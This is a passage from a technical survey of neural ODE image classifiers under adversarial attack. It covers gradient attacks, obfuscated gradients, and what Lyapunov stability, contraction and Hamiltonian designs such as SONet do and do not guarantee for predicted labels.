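# Lyapunov-stable and contractive neural ODE classifiers under adaptive attack

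## Neural ODE classifiers, adversarial attacks and obfuscated gradients

A neural ODE classifier is a neural network, usually one that classifies images, in which at least one layer computes its output by solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE) learned from data. Part of the interest in these classifiers comes from adversarial examples, which are images deliberately altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify them. Mathematicians have long known conditions under which a small disturbance at the start of a process stays small. From about 2020, several groups built such conditions into the learned equation, hoping for a classifier that resists adversarial examples. Their first results looked very good, but some of the attacks they used failed for numerical reasons that had little to do with robustness.

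### From residual networks to neural ODEs

A residual network (ResNet) is a standard design for image recognition. Each of its layers takes in a list of numbers z, the state, and returns z + f(z), where f is a small network with learned weights. With a step size h in front of the correction, the update becomes z + h·f(z), and this is the forward Euler method, the simplest numerical recipe for the equation dz/dt = f(z): compute the rate of change at the current point, move along it for a time h, and repeat. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, let the steps shrink and the layers multiply until only the differential equation remained. The output of their layer is the solution at a chosen time T,

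z(T) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵀ f(z(t), t) dt,

and the map from z(0) to z(T) is called the flow. In a small network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they replaced six residual blocks by one such layer. Test accuracy was 99.58%, against 99.59% for the ResNet, with about a third of the weights.

*Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) gives a tight bound on the distance between a ResNet's states and the solution of the matching ODE. The bound goes to zero with depth only if the functions f vary smoothly from layer to layer, so a theorem about a neural ODE does not carry over to a trained ResNet without further argument.

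Most of these classifiers have three stages. A feature extractor, typically an ordinary convolutional network, turns the image x into a vector z(0). The ODE layer then transforms z(0) into z(T), and a linear readout computes one score, called a logit, for each class from z(T). The class with the highest logit is the prediction. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) describes SODEF, a 2021 design by Kang and colleagues, as having this structure, though its readout may have more than one layer. The attacker changes x and not z(0), so the extractor partly determines how large a disturbance reaches the ODE layer. The extractor may also be robust already. Croce and colleagues tested a SODEF model whose extractor had gone through adversarial training (training on attacked images), so only robustness beyond the extractor's own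 can be attributed to that model's ODE layer.

A computer can only approximate the solution. A fixed-step solver uses preset time steps and does the same arithmetic for every input, so the layer is in effect an ordinary deep network with repeated weights. An adaptive-step solver estimates its own error, typically by comparing two formulas of different accuracy, and adjusts the step size to keep that error below a tolerance. Common examples are DOPRI5, BOSH3 and an adaptive version of Heun's method. Chen and colleagues counted this as an advantage because the amount of computation then scales with the difficulty of the problem. But a tiny change in the image can then alter the sequence of steps as well as the state. The computed output is the exact, smooth solution plus a small error that can vary irregularly between nearby images.

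That error matters because it affects the gradients used in training and in attacks. Training needs the gradient of the loss (a number that measures how wrong the prediction is) with respect to the weights, while an attacker needs its gradient with respect to the pixels. Both can be computed by differentiating through each of the solver's operations, or by the adjoint method that Chen and colleagues adopted, which solves a second equation, da/dt = −aᵀ ∂f/∂z, backwards in time for a(t) = ∂L/∂z(t). Passing a(0) back through the extractor gives the attacker a direction in which to change the image. With either method, the accuracy of that direction depends on the accuracy of the numerical computation.

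### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. For an image x with correct class y and pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the attacker may submit any valid image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and succeeds if the network's top class for x′ is not y. The two most common distance measures are the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the l2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

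On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual perturbation budgets are ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) in l∞ and ε = 0.5 in l2. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. The l∞ budget lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The l2 budget allows a change of just over 2 levels per number if spread evenly, but the attacker may concentrate it on a few pixels instead. The threat model is normally white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence.

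Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Measuring it exactly requires the worst perturbation in the ball for every image, which no practical attack is guaranteed to find. As Croce and colleagues note, a weaker perturbation gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. When two attacks on the same network disagree, the lower figure is the better estimate.

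### The attacks

Most attacks hold the network's weights fixed and adjust the image to raise a loss, usually cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) perturbs an input in one step, x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L), moving every pixel value by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM and used it to cut one MNIST network's accuracy to 10.6% at ε = 0.25.

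Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually from a random starting point, and moves the image back into the allowed ball after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The losses it reached for a given image were nearly the same, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They tested ordinary networks, both naturally and adversarially trained, whose gradients were informative.

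*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which replaces cross-entropy with a margin between logits. In the untargeted form, this is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class, which is positive exactly when the network errs. The original attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of such a term, but PGD can also be run on the margin. This helps when the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, because the cross-entropy gradient then shrinks towards zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero, while the margin's gradient does not shrink in this way.

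*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces Auto-PGD (APGD), which sets the step size automatically, whereas PGD leaves it to the user. APGD starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent moves raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled. The paper also introduces the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the CW margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change this loss.

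AutoAttack, from the same paper, combines four attacks with fixed settings: APGD on cross-entropy; APGD on a targeted DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn; FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision; and the Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if it is still classified correctly under all four. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic classifiers from recent papers. They found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them.

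SPSA and the Square Attack do not use the network's gradients. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of randomly chosen nearby images. The Square Attack needs only the class scores. It is a random search that changes square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack.

A transfer attack computes its examples on one network, the surrogate, and tries them on another. Goodfellow and colleagues found that examples made for one network often fool a second, though usually less often than they fool the first. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against transferred examples and 46% against PGD run on the network itself. A neural ODE classifier's extractor often comes from a complete classifier that has no ODE layer, and that classifier is a convenient surrogate.

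### Adversarial training and TRADES

The standard defence is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as choosing weights that minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y), where L is the loss and the maximum is over all allowed perturbations δ. In practice, each training step perturbs a batch of images with PGD and updates the network on the perturbed images. This multiplies the computation needed for training and lowers accuracy on clean images.

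Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used a toy example to show how robustness can conflict with ordinary accuracy. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the label alternates between two classes in strips of width ε. The best ordinary classifier follows the strips and has 100% accuracy, but a shift of at most ε can move any point into a strip of the other class, so its robust accuracy is 0%. A classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50% on both measures. More generally, they split robust error into natural error, which is the error on unperturbed inputs, and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, adds to the ordinary loss on the clean image a weighted penalty for the largest change that an allowed perturbation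 can make to the prediction. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) gives the penalty for many classes as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions on the clean and perturbed images, which measures how much the two probability distributions differ.

In the evaluation by Croce and Hein, the TRADES network had 84.92% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 53.08% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A wide ResNet trained only on unperturbed images reaches about 95% clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. These figures, from 2018 to 2020, are the right comparison for most of the neural ODE designs because those designs date from the same years or soon after.

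Those designs aim to provide the robustness without the ten-point loss in accuracy. Ideally, as Guglielmi, De Marinis and colleagues (2024) state in *Contractivity of Neural ODEs*, the distance between any two solutions at time T is at most C times their distance at time 0, with C of moderate size. If the form of f guarantees such a bound, natural training might be enough, and the protection would not depend on the particular attack used in training. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) pursued this aim in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*. They reported that their stable architecture, trained naturally, matched adversarial training under PGD and lost no clean accuracy, but they suspected that the robustness might come from obfuscated gradients.

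### Obfuscated gradients

A gradient attack can fail because no adversarial example exists, or because the gradient does not lead to the examples that do exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the second case obfuscated gradients and distinguish three causes. Gradients are shattered when an operation has no derivative or when numerical instability makes the derivative wrong. They are stochastic when the network contains randomness at test time. They vanish or explode when the computation is very deep, particularly when a defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next many times. Of the nine defences the paper examined from one 2018 conference, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely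 on obfuscated gradients.

Two of these causes can affect a neural ODE. An adaptive-step solver can introduce the numerical irregularity, and the layer is a long chain of evaluations of one function. Stability makes the second problem worse. Under dz/dt = −z, a disturbance shrinks by a factor of about 150 between time 0 and time 5, and so does the gradient passed back through the layer. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient alone does no harm. But if solver error or rounding is larger than the remaining gradient, the sign becomes unreliable, and the stability meant to protect the classifier can make the attack miss adversarial examples.

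Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks (those without access to the network's internals) beat white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger ε does not raise the success rate, and an attack with no limit on ε still fails on some images. Results from Croce and Hein illustrate this on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ ε of about 8/255 (robust accuracy in per cent; lower means a stronger attack).

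| Classifier | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Original claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
| Defence by Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
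| k-winners-take-all, 2020 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

For the two adversarially trained networks, the three gradient attacks agree to within about two points, and the Square Attack is weaker, as expected. The Atzmon network appears almost fully robust to attacks that use the cross-entropy loss, but Croce and Hein found that its logits are so large that nearly every entry of the gradient rounds to zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made plain PGD far more effective. The last network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its output discontinuous. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, while a random search that uses no gradients came within two points of the full ensemble.

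### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. The term is unrelated to adaptive-step solvers. For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues proposed BPDA, which runs the real network forwards but replaces the part that causes the problem with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For a neural ODE, a natural substitute would be the same layer solved with fixed steps.

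By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they selected from leading conferences, using only well-known tools. Many of the original papers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks were mostly simpler than those in the original papers, often plain gradient ascent on a better loss, but no single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein likewise offered AutoAttack as a minimum test. It is an even weaker test for a classifier with an ODE layer because, as Croce and colleagues note, AutoAttack was built for static networks and iterative computation at test time can keep it from working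 properly.

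## What a stable flow guarantees about a predicted label

The theorems behind the stable neural ODE designs concern how far apart two solutions of a differential equation can end up and which states they approach. The predicted label also depends on which side of the network's decision boundary the final state falls on.

### Stability of an equilibrium point

An equilibrium point of dz/dt = f(z) is a state z* with f(z*) = 0, so a solution that starts there stays there. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) gives the standard definitions of stability. The point is Lyapunov-stable if, for every distance r > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every solution starting within δ of z* stays within r of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all solutions that start close enough converge to it. It is exponentially stable if solutions that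 start close enough also satisfy ‖z(t) − z*‖ ≤ K·exp(−λt)·‖z(0) − z*‖ for some λ > 0 and K ≥ 1. If K is well above 1, a perturbation may grow considerably before it decays.

Lyapunov stability alone does little to protect a classifier against perturbations. Under dz/dt = 0, every state is a Lyapunov-stable equilibrium point, and the layer returns its input with the perturbation unchanged. In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Ding and colleagues (2021) use "Lyapunov-stable" in a stricter sense, requiring every eigenvalue of the Jacobian of f (its matrix of partial derivatives) at z* to have a negative real part. This makes z* exponentially stable and rules out dz/dt = 0.

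The basin of attraction of z* is the set of all starting states whose solutions converge to z*. The eigenvalue test shows that a basin exists, and the usual tool for showing how far it extends is a Lyapunov function, which Ahmadi and Parrilo describe as energy-like. This is a quantity V(z) that is zero at z*, positive elsewhere, and decreasing along every solution, so that ⟨∇V, f⟩ < 0 away from z*. It can be used without solving the differential equation. If V decreases throughout a bounded set of the form V < c, no solution can leave that set, and the whole set lies inside the basin.

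### Two attractors and two labels

The scalar equation dz/dt = z − z³ has equilibrium points at −1, 0 and +1. The slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3z², is −2 at −1 and +1, so these points attract nearby solutions. The slope is +1 at 0, so 0 repels them. Along a solution, the function V = (z − 1)² changes at the rate −2z(1 + z)(z − 1)². This rate is negative for every positive z except 1, so every solution that starts at a positive z converges to +1. By symmetry, every solution that starts at a negative z converges to −1, which makes 0 the boundary between the two basins.

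For a positive start z₀, the exact solution is

z(T) = [1 + (z₀⁻² − 1)·exp(−2T)]^(−1/2),

and a negative start gives the mirror image. Suppose that a classifier has this equation as its ODE layer, runs it to T = 5, and predicts one class for positive and the other for negative final states.

| Two starting states | Distance at time 0 | States at T = 5 | Distance at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.1 | both within 0.00002 of 1 | 0.000007 |
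| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.991 and 0.999 | 0.008 |
| 0.05 and −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.991 and −0.991 | 1.98 |

The same perturbation of 0.1 shrinks more than 13,000-fold in the first row and grows about 20-fold in the last. When a stable flow has more than one attractor, it shrinks differences between points in the same basin and magnifies differences between points on opposite sides of a basin boundary.

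Solutions of this equation never cross 0, so z(5) always has the same sign as z(0). A classifier that reads this sign therefore gives the same labels, and has the same robust accuracy, with or without the ODE layer. An attacker who can move the state from 0.05 to −0.05 changes the label in both cases. The layer matters if the readout threshold is badly placed. With a threshold at 0.5, a start at 0.3 gets the wrong label without the layer and the right one with it, because the flow turns the condition z(5) > 0.5 into z(0) > 0.0039. This moves the effective decision boundary almost to the edge of the basin. The move helps to the extent that the edge is further from the images' features than the old boundary was, which a stability theorem does not establish.

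Trained networks show the same magnification. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026), in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, trained neural ODEs with a two-dimensional state to separate two interleaved half-moons of points. They computed the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent on a grid of starting states. This exponent is the average exponential rate at which the flow stretches a tiny perturbation in the worst direction between time 0 and time T. In the two-attractor equation, it is exactly 1 at the edge. In the trained models, the largest exponents formed a narrow ridge along the boundary between the classes, both for a model with fixed weights and for one whose weights changed four times during the integration. The ridge did not match the boundary exactly, because the boundary also depends on the final linear readout, which the exponent leaves out.

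### The logarithmic norm

A bound on how fast two solutions can separate needs no equilibrium point. Let d be the Euclidean distance between two solutions u and v. The rate of change of d²/2 is ⟨f(u) − f(v), u − v⟩. If this never exceeds μd², then

d(T) ≤ exp(μT)·d(0).

Guglielmi and colleagues derive the constant C of their stability condition in this way. A suitable μ is the largest value, over a convex region that contains both solutions, of the logarithmic norm

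μ₂(J) = largest eigenvalue of (J + Jᵀ)/2.

(J + Jᵀ)/2 is the symmetric part of the Jacobian J. If μ is negative, the two solutions approach each other from the start, and if μ = 0, the distance between them never increases.

In one dimension μ₂(J) is the slope 1 − 3z². Solutions that start at 0.8 and 0.9 stay between 0.8 and 1, where the slope is at most −0.92, so the bound on their distance at T = 5 is 0.1·exp(−4.6), or about 0.001. The true distance is about 135 times smaller, because the slope falls to −2 as the solutions approach +1, while the bound uses −0.92 throughout. For starts at 0.05 and −0.05 the largest slope is +1, and the resulting bound of 14.8 is correct but useless.

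This flow is not contractive on the whole line in any norm, because the distance between its equilibrium points at −1 and +1 never changes. A flow in which all solutions approach each other has at most one equilibrium point, so contractive designs cannot have a separate attractor for each class.

### Negative eigenvalues and temporary growth

Eigenvalues and the logarithmic norm can disagree once the state has two or more dimensions. Take the linear equation dz/dt = Jz with

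J = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]].

The linear system dx/dt = Jx with J = [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] has both eigenvalues equal to −1, so the origin is exponentially stable and every solution converges to it. The symmetric part of J is [[−1, 5], [5, −1]], with eigenvalues 4 and −6, so μ₂(J) = 4 and some perturbations grow at first. A perturbation (0, 0.1) of the origin becomes exp(−t)·(t, 0.1) at time t. At t = 1 it is about (0.37, 0.04), which is 3.7 times its original length, and it stays longer than the original until t ≈ 3.6. At t = 5 it has shrunk to about a third of its original length, whereas an estimate from the eigenvalues alone would have it shrink by a factor of about 150. A readout that changes its answer when the first coordinate passes 0.2 would therefore misclassify the perturbed input at T = 1, even though the origin is exponentially stable.

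Physicists call this effect non-normal amplification. A matrix is normal if it commutes with its transpose, and the eigenvalues of a normal matrix determine how the length of a solution evolves. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) explains that for other matrices, the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part sets the initial growth rate, temporary growth must occur whenever that eigenvalue is positive, and the eigenvalues of J govern only the long run. *Non-normality, reactivity, and intrinsic stochasticity in neural dynamics* (2018) calls a stable equilibrium with such temporary growth "stable but reactive". A non-normal matrix does not always produce temporary growth. Replacing the 10 in the matrix above with a number b between 0 and 2 leaves the matrix non-normal, but μ₂ = −1 + b/2 is then negative and every perturbation shrinks from the start. *Topological resilience in non-normal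 networked systems* (2017) compares two matrices with the same long-run decay rate, only one of which produces temporary growth, and concludes that eigenvalues alone cannot describe such systems.

The result also depends on the choice of norm. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10 before taking lengths, the matrix in the new coordinates is [[−1, 1], [0, −1]], whose logarithmic norm is −0.5, so the flow is contractive in that norm. Converting back to ordinary length introduces a factor of 10, so the perturbation is at most 10·exp(−0.5t) times its original size. At t = 1 this bound is 6.1, much closer to the true 3.7 than the Euclidean bound of exp(4) ≈ 55, but it still allows growth. A theorem about contraction in some norm therefore has to be read together with the conversion factor to the norm that limits the attacker.

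If the Jacobian changes along the solution, as it does in a nonlinear network, growth can continue indefinitely. Guglielmi and colleagues warn that negative eigenvalues at every moment do not guarantee stability. For example, let dz/dt = A(t)z in two dimensions, with A(t) = −I + 1.5·v·vᵀ + R, where v = (cos t, −sin t) and R = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]. The eigenvalues of A(t) have real part −0.25 at every t, yet the solution exp(t/2)·(−cos t, sin t) grows without limit. The logarithmic norm is 0.5 throughout, so the bound exp(μT) is exact here.

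### From distances to labels

Even a flow that shrinks every perturbation from the first moment can make a label easier to change. Zhao, Kang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on SODEF, argue in *Adversarial Robustness in Graph Neural Networks* (2023) that Lyapunov stability alone does not imply adversarial robustness. Their example is a linear system whose first coordinate decays as exp(−t) and whose second decays as exp(−5t). All solutions converge to the origin, and μ₂ = −1. Suppose the readout predicts class 1 when the second coordinate is larger than the first, and an input starts at (0, 1). Without the flow, an attacker would have to raise the first coordinate by 1 to change the label. After the flow has run to time T, raising it by exp(−4T) is enough, because the distance to the decision boundary has shrunk far more than the perturbation has. The required change is 0.018 at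 T = 1 and about 0.000000002 at T = 5.

Zhao and colleagues state that this happens for any linear readout, but one that uses only the sign of the second coordinate gives the right label at every T, provided that the computer can still resolve a number of about 10⁻¹¹. Training might or might not find such a readout. Even with this exception, whether a label is protected depends on the size of the perturbation relative to the margin, and a theorem about distances bounds only the perturbation.

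Kuehn and Wöhrer saw this in practice. When they penalised large exponents over the whole integration time, the exponents fell almost everywhere by a similar amount, but the predictions barely changed because the linear readout compensated for the weaker flow. Penalising only the first 2 of the 10 time units did widen the band of inputs on which the model was nearly undecided. They count this as a gain in robustness, partly because attacked inputs may be easier to detect there. The gain is limited, since widening this band need not move the decision boundary.

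Even if a design has one attractor per class and a readout that respects the basins, a stability theorem falls short of guaranteeing a robust label in four ways.

Asymptotic stability puts no lower limit on the size of the basin. The equation dz/dt = z − z³/r² has attractors at +r and −r, with slope −2 at both for every r. The edge of each basin is at 0, a distance r from the attractor, so the eigenvalue test gives the same result whether the edge is 1 away or 0.001 away. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the stable neighbourhood may be very small if attractors of different classes lie close together. They choose the final layer to push the classes apart, but this does not measure the basins. Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that deciding whether a ball of radius 1 lies inside the basin of an equilibrium point is NP-hard for equations with cubic polynomials on the right-hand side. They also show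 that an algorithm can check exponential stability at a point in polynomial time. The hardness result concerns the worst case and polynomial equations, so it does not exclude useful bounds for a particular network, but it explains why designers check the eigenvalues and do not measure the basin.

Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, add that even a large basin may not match the classifier's decision regions. Earlier designs impose stability on the flow but leave the decision to a separate linear layer, so the two need not coincide. Luo et al. attribute much of the accuracy that stable designs lose to this mismatch.

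The integration also stops at a finite T, while convergence is guaranteed only as t goes to infinity. The argument of Kang and colleagues holds for "large enough T", and how large T must be depends on the input. In the two-attractor equation, a start at 0.05 reaches 0.9 at time 3.7, and a start at 0.001 takes until 7.6. Starting ten times closer to the edge of the basin adds about 2.3 units of time, so no fixed T is long enough for the whole basin. With the readout threshold at 0.5 and T = 5, starts at 0.003 and 0.005 end at 0.41 and 0.60 and receive different labels, although they lie on the same solution curve and would both eventually converge to +1. Kuehn and Wöhrer note that this can also happen in trained models, so they prefer finite-time exponents to the behaviour as t goes to infinity.

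These theorems do not cover the feature extractor. Kang and colleagues assume only that it is continuous and maps different images to different features. Luo and colleagues assume a Lipschitz constant L, so two features are at most L times as far apart as their images. Ordinary networks satisfy that assumption, but L may be very large. On CIFAR-10, the l∞ budget of 8/255 allows a change with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, so the state entering the ODE layer may move by as much as 1.74·L. A theorem about starts within δ of an equilibrium point applies to every permitted attack only if 1.74·L is below δ and the clean feature sits at the equilibrium point. There is good reason to doubt that a naturally trained extractor keeps features within δ, since small pixel changes can carry an ordinary classifier's features across the decision boundary. If a feature lands in the wrong basin, the stable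 flow takes it to the wrong attractor and makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Finally, training enforces the stability conditions only at particular points and only on average. Kang and colleagues require the diagonal entries of the Jacobian to be negative in expectation over the features, and their training loss penalises violations at the features of the training images. In the two-attractor equation, a feature at 1 has slope −2 and a feature at 0.2 has slope +0.88. Their mean is −0.56, which satisfies the condition, although perturbations at 0.2 grow at first. Even if every training feature satisfied the condition, a test image may start anywhere between them, where training has checked neither the direction of the flow nor its Jacobian. Kang and colleagues show that for any finite set of points there is a smooth f that makes all of them attracting equilibrium points. They also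 show that no continuous f can do this for almost all features when these fill a continuous region, because an attracting equilibrium point has no other equilibrium points in its immediate neighbourhood. Between two neighbouring attractors on a line there must be a repelling point, so adding an attractor for each training image divides the line into ever narrower basins. An edge between two basins of the same class does no harm if the readout gives both attractors the same label. Luo and colleagues object that such designs pull a perturbed image back to its own clean feature when it would be enough to keep it in the region of its class.

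## Skew-symmetric and Hamiltonian dynamics

The oldest stable designs use flows without attractors. Such flows have no basins of attraction, and so no basin boundaries along which they could magnify a perturbation. These designs are meant to keep the distance between two solutions roughly constant, using an idea from mechanics, where a frictionless system conserves its energy.

### Rotations and conserved energy

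A square matrix A is skew-symmetric, or antisymmetric, if Aᵀ = −A. Under dz/dt = Az, the squared length of z changes at the rate 2zᵀAz. This rate is zero because a number equals its own transpose, so zᵀAz = zᵀAᵀz = −zᵀAz. Every solution therefore keeps its length. The difference between two solutions of a linear equation is also a solution, so the distance between them stays constant too. The simplest case is [[0, −1], [1, 0]], which rotates the plane.

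In the terms used earlier, μ₂ = 0 and C = 1. That does not help a classifier by itself, because a rotation followed by a linear readout is another linear readout, and the rotation does not change a state's distance from the decision boundary. The layer needs a nonlinear activation function to learn more than a linear classifier can, but the argument that distances stay constant relies on linearity.

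Hamiltonian systems extend part of this argument to nonlinear equations. They split the state into positions q and momenta p and derive the motion from one function H(q, p), the energy:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

Along a solution, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0, so the energy is constant. The flow also preserves volume, because the rate at which it expands a small region of states is the sum of the diagonal entries of the vector field's Jacobian, and these entries, ∂²H/∂q∂p and −∂²H/∂p∂q, cancel in pairs. This rules out attractors. An asymptotically stable equilibrium point, for example, would draw a ball of starting states into an ever smaller neighbourhood, shrinking its volume to zero. Equilibrium points can still be Lyapunov-stable.

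Hamiltonian flows preserve volume, but they can still increase the distance between solutions. With H = qp, the flow stretches q by exp(T) and shrinks p by the same factor, so a perturbation of q grows 148-fold by T = 5. Distances can grow even around a Lyapunov-stable point. With H = (q² + p²)²/4, every solution circles the origin at a constant radius r with angular speed r². If two solutions start at the same angle with radii 1 and 1.1, the distance between them grows from 0.1 to 1.06 by T = 5 because the outer one rotates faster.

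### Haber and Ruthotto's networks

In *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, Haber and Ruthotto (2017) wanted to train very deep residual networks, whose gradients tend to explode or vanish. They treated such a network as a forward Euler discretization of dy/dt = σ(Kᵀy + b), where σ is the activation function and K and b are the weights at time t. They considered the equation stable if no eigenvalue of its Jacobian has a positive real part and K changes slowly enough.

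Haber and Ruthotto illustrated this condition with three small networks, each with ten identical layers and two features. With K = [[2, −2], [0, 2]], whose eigenvalues are both 2, two nearby inputs diverged in opposite directions. With K = [[−2, 0], [2, −2]], whose eigenvalues are both −2, all inputs moved towards the origin. Haber and Ruthotto rejected this network as well, because contraction erases the differences between inputs and makes the gradients vanish. With K = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], whose eigenvalues are ±i, the features rotated and kept their distances from one another. They concluded that the real parts of the eigenvalues should be close to zero, and mentioned adversarial attacks as an example of the sensitivity of unstable networks.

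Their first design replaces the weight matrix by (K − Kᵀ − γI)/2, which is skew-symmetric apart from a small damping term γ. The damping is needed because an Euler step moves along the tangent of a circle and lands slightly outside it. For an eigenvalue iω, a step of size h multiplies the length of the state by √(1 + h²ω²), which exceeds 1 for every h. With ω = 1, ten steps of 0.1 add 5% to the length, while ten steps of 1, the step size of an ordinary ResNet, multiply it by 32. Damping moves the eigenvalues to −γ/2 ± iω, and if σ is the identity, the length never grows when h ≤ γ/(ω² + γ²/4).

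The other design that matters here couples two groups of features, y and z:

dy/dt = σ(Kz + b), dz/dt = −σ(Kᵀy + b).

K need not be square, and the Jacobian has no eigenvalue with a positive real part for any K. Haber and Ruthotto used Verlet integration instead of Euler steps, since it updates the two groups alternately and suits systems that conserve energy. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) applied the design to convolutional networks, again arguing for stability from the Jacobian. *Stable Tensor Neural Networks for Rapid Deep Learning* (2018) uses a similar structure with the same two conditions, a small step and weights that change gradually from layer to layer.

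These networks are usually called Hamiltonian-inspired because, as *A unified framework for Hamiltonian deep neural networks* (2021) points out, the original papers give no precise energy function for them. The flow still preserves volume, since the rate of change of y depends only on z and vice versa. If K and b are constant in time and S is an antiderivative of σ, the sum of S over all entries of Kz + b and Kᵀy + b is also conserved, because the two terms in its rate of change cancel. In general, this sum is not the squared length of the state.

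### SONet and its theorem

Huang and colleagues turned this structure into a defence, the Stabilized neural ODE Network (SONet). An ordinary residual block has two weight matrices. One maps the input x to an intermediate layer z, and the other maps z to the correction that the block adds to x. SONet lets x and z evolve together and ties the second matrix to the first, so that one is W and the other −Wᵀ:

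dz/dt = σ(Wx − γz), dx/dt = σ(−Wᵀz − γx).

The output is z at the final time. If σ is the identity and γ = 0, the combined state u = (x, z) obeys du/dt = Au with A = [[0, −Wᵀ], [W, 0]], which is skew-symmetric, so the block rotates its input. In the blocks that extract features, z starts as a copy of x. In the last block, which produces the class scores, z starts as a vector of ones because nothing is known about the label in advance. Tying the weights also halves the number of parameters.

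Their theorem assumes that σ is strictly increasing, which excludes ReLU, and that γ is small but positive. Under these assumptions, for every δ there is an ε such that inputs within ε of each other have outputs within δ of each other at every integration time. An ordinary neural ODE is also continuous, but its ε may shrink toward zero as the integration time grows.

The proof starts from the Jacobian J = D(A − γI), where D is the diagonal matrix of slopes of σ. J has the same eigenvalues as D^(1/2)(A − γI)D^(1/2). The symmetric part of that matrix is −γD, so all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. This step is correct. Huang and colleagues then conclude that the length of (x, z) never exceeds its starting value, which would make the output at most √2 times as long as the input.

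That conclusion does not follow, because a perturbation can grow even when the eigenvalues of J all have negative real parts. The symmetric part of J itself is (DA − AD)/2 − γD, and its first term is zero only if the units that W connects all have the same slope.

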